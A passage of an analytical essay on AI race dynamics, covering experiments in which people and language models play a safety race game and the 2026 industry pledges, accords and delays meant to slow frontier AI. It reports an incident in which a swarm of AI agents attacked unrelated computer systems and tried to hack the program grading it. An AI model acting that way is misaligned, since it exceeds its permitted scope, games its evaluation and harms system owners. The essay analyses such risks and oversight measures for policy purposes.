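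The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, emphasises another result. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Unsafe moves create a lead, so the leaders include many people who were racing anyway.

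People were also much less predictable than the strategies in evolutionary models. If players strongly copy success, the researchers' model predicts almost constant Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60 per cent and almost none above it, but no such drop occurred. To match the data, the researchers had to set the intensity of selection to 0.01 and add frequent random changes of strategy. At that intensity, a player copies someone who earned 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time. The sharp boundaries between zones in the theoretical race would be hard to see among players like these, though companies with far more than £2 at stake might respond more strongly to payoffs.

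### Language models in the same race

Researchers can easily test language models on many versions of a race. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven models play the two-player version and compared them with the human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
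| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did. But a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did, was of little use in predicting the model's next move. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was high, so its average of 33 per cent is a poor guide to how it would play at any particular level of risk.

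Each model also tended to play in only a few ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns. People's games covered all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulation in which copies of one model play every company would therefore miss much of the variety among human players.

Telling a model that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that received these descriptions. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how often they played Unsafe. An AI agent's behavior in a race may therefore depend heavily on what its operator tells it about risk, and cautious play under one prompt is weak evidence that the agent will be cautious under another.

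Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither shows the steady increase one might expect from the theory, in which more competitors make safety harder to sustain. This is weak evidence against the theory, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of players.

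A model may make a sensible-looking move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22 per cent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17 per cent of the time.

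The same small model never played Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, at any level of risk. When the prompt told a different story with the same rules, it played Unsafe up to about a third of the time. Larger models may follow the game much better, but the study did not run this test on its seven main models.

### Mechanisms not yet tested in a race

Neither race study tested commitments, sanctions or exclusion, and no newer race experiment seems to have done so. Players in both studies could respond to a rival only by racing too. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future work. The language-model study did not include regulation or let players communicate. The evidence that deposits and expulsion can work comes from games without a prize for speed.

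The payoffs in the human experiment suggest roughly how strong a mechanism would have to be. A player whose rival is always Safe can gain about 38 points by being Unsafe when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, 43 when it is 60, and 50 when it is 10. To remove the temptation, a deposit that players lost after any Unsafe move would have to exceed these gains, so it would have to be around half the prize. No AI company could put up half the value of a decisive lead in AI. Smaller deposits might still help players coordinate, as they did in the public goods experiments, but a prize for speed could easily outweigh that effect.

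A sanction on speed looks more promising. If a referee took back the half-step that a single Unsafe round gains, the race would end in a tie. The Unsafe player would earn about 56 points at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 53 at 90 per cent, less than the 59 from staying Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the gain from playing Unsafe would shrink from about 50 points to less than 1. But the referee would have to detect the Unsafe move and cancel the lead before the race ended.

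## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the head of one frontier AI company called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of two rivals supported the call. By early December six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and one had delayed training its next model. Unlike the players in experiments, these companies could choose the terms of their promises, and they mostly left out terms that would penalize cheating or refusing.

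### Earlier promises and their escape clauses

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

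This promise applied even to a company whose rivals were going ahead. But each company set its own limits and decided for itself whether a model exceeded them.

The companies' own policies gave them more freedom to respond to competitors with weaker safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted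 similar ones.

These clauses resemble the threat to race that holds back outsiders in Han and colleagues' model, but they are much weaker threats. A company may respond but doesn't have to, so a rival cannot count on a response. OpenAI's clause also applies only after the rival has released its system, which is too late in a short race. The clauses could also start a chain reaction, since a company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's extra conditions are a sensible protection against this if OpenAI applies them honestly.

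In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new policy dropped an earlier promise not to train more powerful models until adequate safeguards were ready. Instead, Anthropic said it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. If every developer followed that rule, only the leader would have to slow down, and only until a rival caught up.

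### The call to pace the frontier

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

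Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
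- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic thus promised on its own to let outside evaluators check its work, while the limits on speed depended on other companies and governments. This order is reasonable because a limit that nobody can check would achieve little. Fudenberg and Koh also recommend this kind of evaluator.

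*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's, Elon Musk, both responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call for a global slowdown as gaining traction. But developers can express this kind of support without giving anything up, and it does not bind them. It could still help if the race is a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have an incentive to speed up, whatever the others do.

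### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then wrote the draft, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

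Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
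- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord itself creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

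The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October and agreed on a timetable with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

| By the end of | Each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say when it will introduce technical controls |
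| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord provides stronger checks than the Seoul commitments, which had no outside auditor. However, the Seoul signatories promised not to build a model whose risks they couldn't control. The accord requires a company to fix the problems that its controls reveal, but not to hold back a model until they are fixed. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, which is why Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

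The auditor's task is also narrow. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with controls designed to do little. The value of the audits depends largely on the minimum standards due in January and on whether all six companies set them at a similar level.

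Each company also hires its own auditor. In the model of Bova and colleagues, private regulators invest in good testing only if the government takes back their payment when they miss unsafe behaviour. The accord has no such arrangement, and an auditor that finds serious problems may worry about losing its client. The board committee could offset some of this, because a director who has received a written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance after an accident.

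Even so, the accord roughly follows LaCroix and Mohseni's advice to start with modest demands. It set up regular meetings, brought six companies into the same scheme within weeks, and added deadlines two months later. But stronger demands would have to follow before the danger arrives.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft, and was not responding to any incident.

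Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, and considers this one of several costly actions.

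Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Much of the difference between the length of the delay and its effect is probably because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals have not stopped.

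In Gan's three-lab model, if one lab reached the end of the takeoff period six weeks later than planned, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 74. A delay of two or three days would reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both estimates are rough and exclude any response from rivals.

This measures only the time gained. Better security for the weights could matter more, since anyone who stole them would immediately have the model's capabilities, without Anthropic's safeguards or any promise to pace development. If six weeks of work prevented such a theft, the delay would have been worth far more than three days.

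The pause in releases could also create the kind of hidden progress that weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could offset this, but only if rivals learn enough from them to be confident that Anthropic is not racing in secret.

### What each pledge asks and enforces

The table compares what each pledge requires, how anyone would know that a company had broken it, and what would follow.

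| | Seoul commitments | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | White House accord | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as contributing? | Publishing risk limits, and stopping if a model exceeds them | Giving outsiders the access of an employee | Running safety controls and having others check them | Starting pretraining in January instead of November |
| Who checks? | The company | The evaluators | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, perhaps with its evaluators |
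| What does a cheat lose? | Reputation | Reputation, if the evaluators report it | Reputation and goodwill at the White House | Reputation |
| What does an outsider still gain? | Lower risk and the published frameworks | Lower risk, without letting anyone in | Lower risk, without paying for audits | Lower risk and six weeks to catch up |
| What do members do if one leaves? | No agreed response | There are no other members | No agreed response | There are no other members |

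The bottom row shows the largest difference between the pledges and the mechanisms in the theory. When somebody defects in the theory, members of a climate club charge them tariffs, players who match the average invest less, and committed signatories race. If Meta left the accord, the other five signatories would have no agreed response. They would presumably keep their controls, which protect them from expensive accidents anyway, and Meta would keep most of the benefit.

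A company that cheats might lose more than the table shows, because American law already punishes some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public claims mislead consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that deceives them. A company that announced an audit and never held one could face a penalty even though the accord sets none. This would work like the voluntary commitments described by Han and colleagues, but it would also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

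### Slowing down alone or on condition

Anthropic's delay was unilateral, so rivals could benefit from it without doing anything in return. People disagree about whether a careful developer should delay unilaterally or promise restraint only if others match it.

A developer that acts alone can start immediately, without negotiations, a new law or permission, and its evaluators and security staff learn things that a later agreement would need. Amodei also believes that good examples spread through what the second essay calls a Race to the Top. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

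In terms of the public goods game, this makes part of the benefit private. In the five-player example, a contributor needs a private reward of just over 0.4, in better staff or more customers, to have no reason to defect. With a race prize of 10, it needs more than 8.4. So the Race to the Top may well lead companies to use evaluators, publish tests and adopt other practices that cost a small part of their income. It seems much less likely to lead them to accept delays, which could make them lose the race. The evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account, and the practices that recruits notice may not be the ones that prevent a catastrophe.

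Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that leading accelerates the whole field. A company that slows down alone gives up some of the lead that makes others imitate it.

The case for conditions is that they give rivals a reason to match a delay. Suppose Anthropic leads one rival by ten weeks. If it delays alone for six weeks, the lead shrinks to four, but if both delay for six weeks, the lead stays at ten and both have time for safety work. Anthropic announced that it would resume in January without asking anything of its rivals, so a rival would gain nothing from Anthropic by matching the delay. The payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game likewise favour copying a rival's last move over always playing Safe.

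Conditional offers can also fail. Each company may wait for another to go first, and none can tell whether its condition has been met without access to its rivals' internal operations. Other countries did not match Europe's conditional climate offers, partly because each would have received only a small share of the benefit. That precedent is less discouraging for AI because there are far fewer frontier developers than countries. If three companies are responsible for most of the danger, each can expect its own risk to fall noticeably when the other two slow down.

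A company could combine the two approaches by delaying for six weeks unconditionally and promising six more if two named rivals let evaluators confirm that they were delaying too. The first six weeks would show that the company was serious, and the promise of six more would give the rivals a reason to delay. The plan would still fail if a rival expected to win by continuing, and the companies would need a way to coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

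Neither approach helps if pacing is too weak for the danger. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts this would want conditions under which development stops completely, but neither the accord nor the six-week delay includes any.

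### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If five companies agreed to train fewer models or release them later, a court could see this as a cartel that limits output, and good intentions may not be a defence. An engineers' society once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

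Unilateral restraint avoids this antitrust objection because it involves no agreement. The conditional promises that do best in many of the models are more exposed to it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A public offer to pause if a rival pauses concerns safety rather than prices, but a careful lawyer would notice that it also proposes cooperation between competitors.

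The usual reply is that a government can remove the problem. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would not be an agreement among competitors, and American courts generally allow companies to lobby together for such a law. Congress could also exempt safety agreements that a regulator has approved. The White House's presence at the accord's meetings would not protect a private deal to slow down, because an official's encouragement alone is not enough. Common testing standards are easier to defend than common limits on speed, which may be partly why the accord contains only standards.

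Amodei's second essay proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Such a law would be the kind of common rule that does much better than individual restraint in Gan's model. It would bind companies whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or agency could punish companies that broke it. But it would first have to pass, and it would reach only companies under American jurisdiction.

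### Trust and the advantage of incumbents

Karpf accepts that a commercial race can produce terrible outcomes and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but objects to letting Amodei, or the industry, decide how the regulation should work. When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might like a rule that slows everyone down.

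This suspicion has some basis. In the example with a ten-week lead, a common speed limit preserves that lead and denies the follower a chance to overtake. Evaluators and audits also cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one. The head of one of the companies that must follow the accord's rules wrote their first draft, which adds to the suspicion.

Amodei can reply that Anthropic made sacrifices before asking anyone else to. A unilateral delay lets rivals catch up, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not choose one. Embedded evaluators should also reduce the need to trust the company, since they can see its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic can send them away, because they are there by invitation.

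The companies' uneven record on their earlier White House commitments gives little reason to trust them without checks. That distrust matters for deciding who should write and enforce the limits, but it is no reason to prefer an unlimited race among the same companies. A rule that benefits incumbents can still reduce danger, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where fewer competitors make a catastrophe less likely. A legislature could respond to the objection by setting the limits itself, letting regulators choose the evaluators, and exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier.

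### Outsiders at home and in China

Microsoft and Amazon both signed in Seoul but not at the White House. They are the easiest outsiders to reach because they are American companies, and Congress could apply the rules to them. They also run the two largest cloud computing businesses, so a plan to deny computing power to unsafe developers would need their cooperation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did sign at the White House, but it promised nothing about whom it sells to. The accord therefore has no counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, even though the company best placed to apply them is a member.

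The pledges are harder to extend to Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Auditors can't recall weights that have been published, and neither can a developer that pauses its releases.

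An American law would not bind these developers, but several measures could affect them:

- Export controls on advanced chips can slow them down. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement on safety. They lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more room to pace. They also give China less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down, and they have no effect on chips that a developer already owns.
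- The US government can refuse to buy their models and keep them out of sensitive infrastructure. This would cost the developers some business, but a company that gives its model away has less revenue to lose than one that sells it, and private users could still download it.
- American companies can publish their safety methods. A Chinese developer with better safeguards is less dangerous to everyone.
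- The two governments can make an agreement that each enforces on its own companies. Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that at least one Chinese developer was willing to join an international promise, although a weakly enforced one.

The prospects for an agreement between the governments were mixed in the autumn of 2026. In the second essay Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit what either side may build, however. Within days of the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with President Xi.

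The size of the American lead limits how long the companies can slow down without China. A joint six-week delay by all the American frontier companies would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei hopes that slowing down would give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the lead, so American restraint cannot provide that time unless export controls widen the lead or Chinese developers also slow down.
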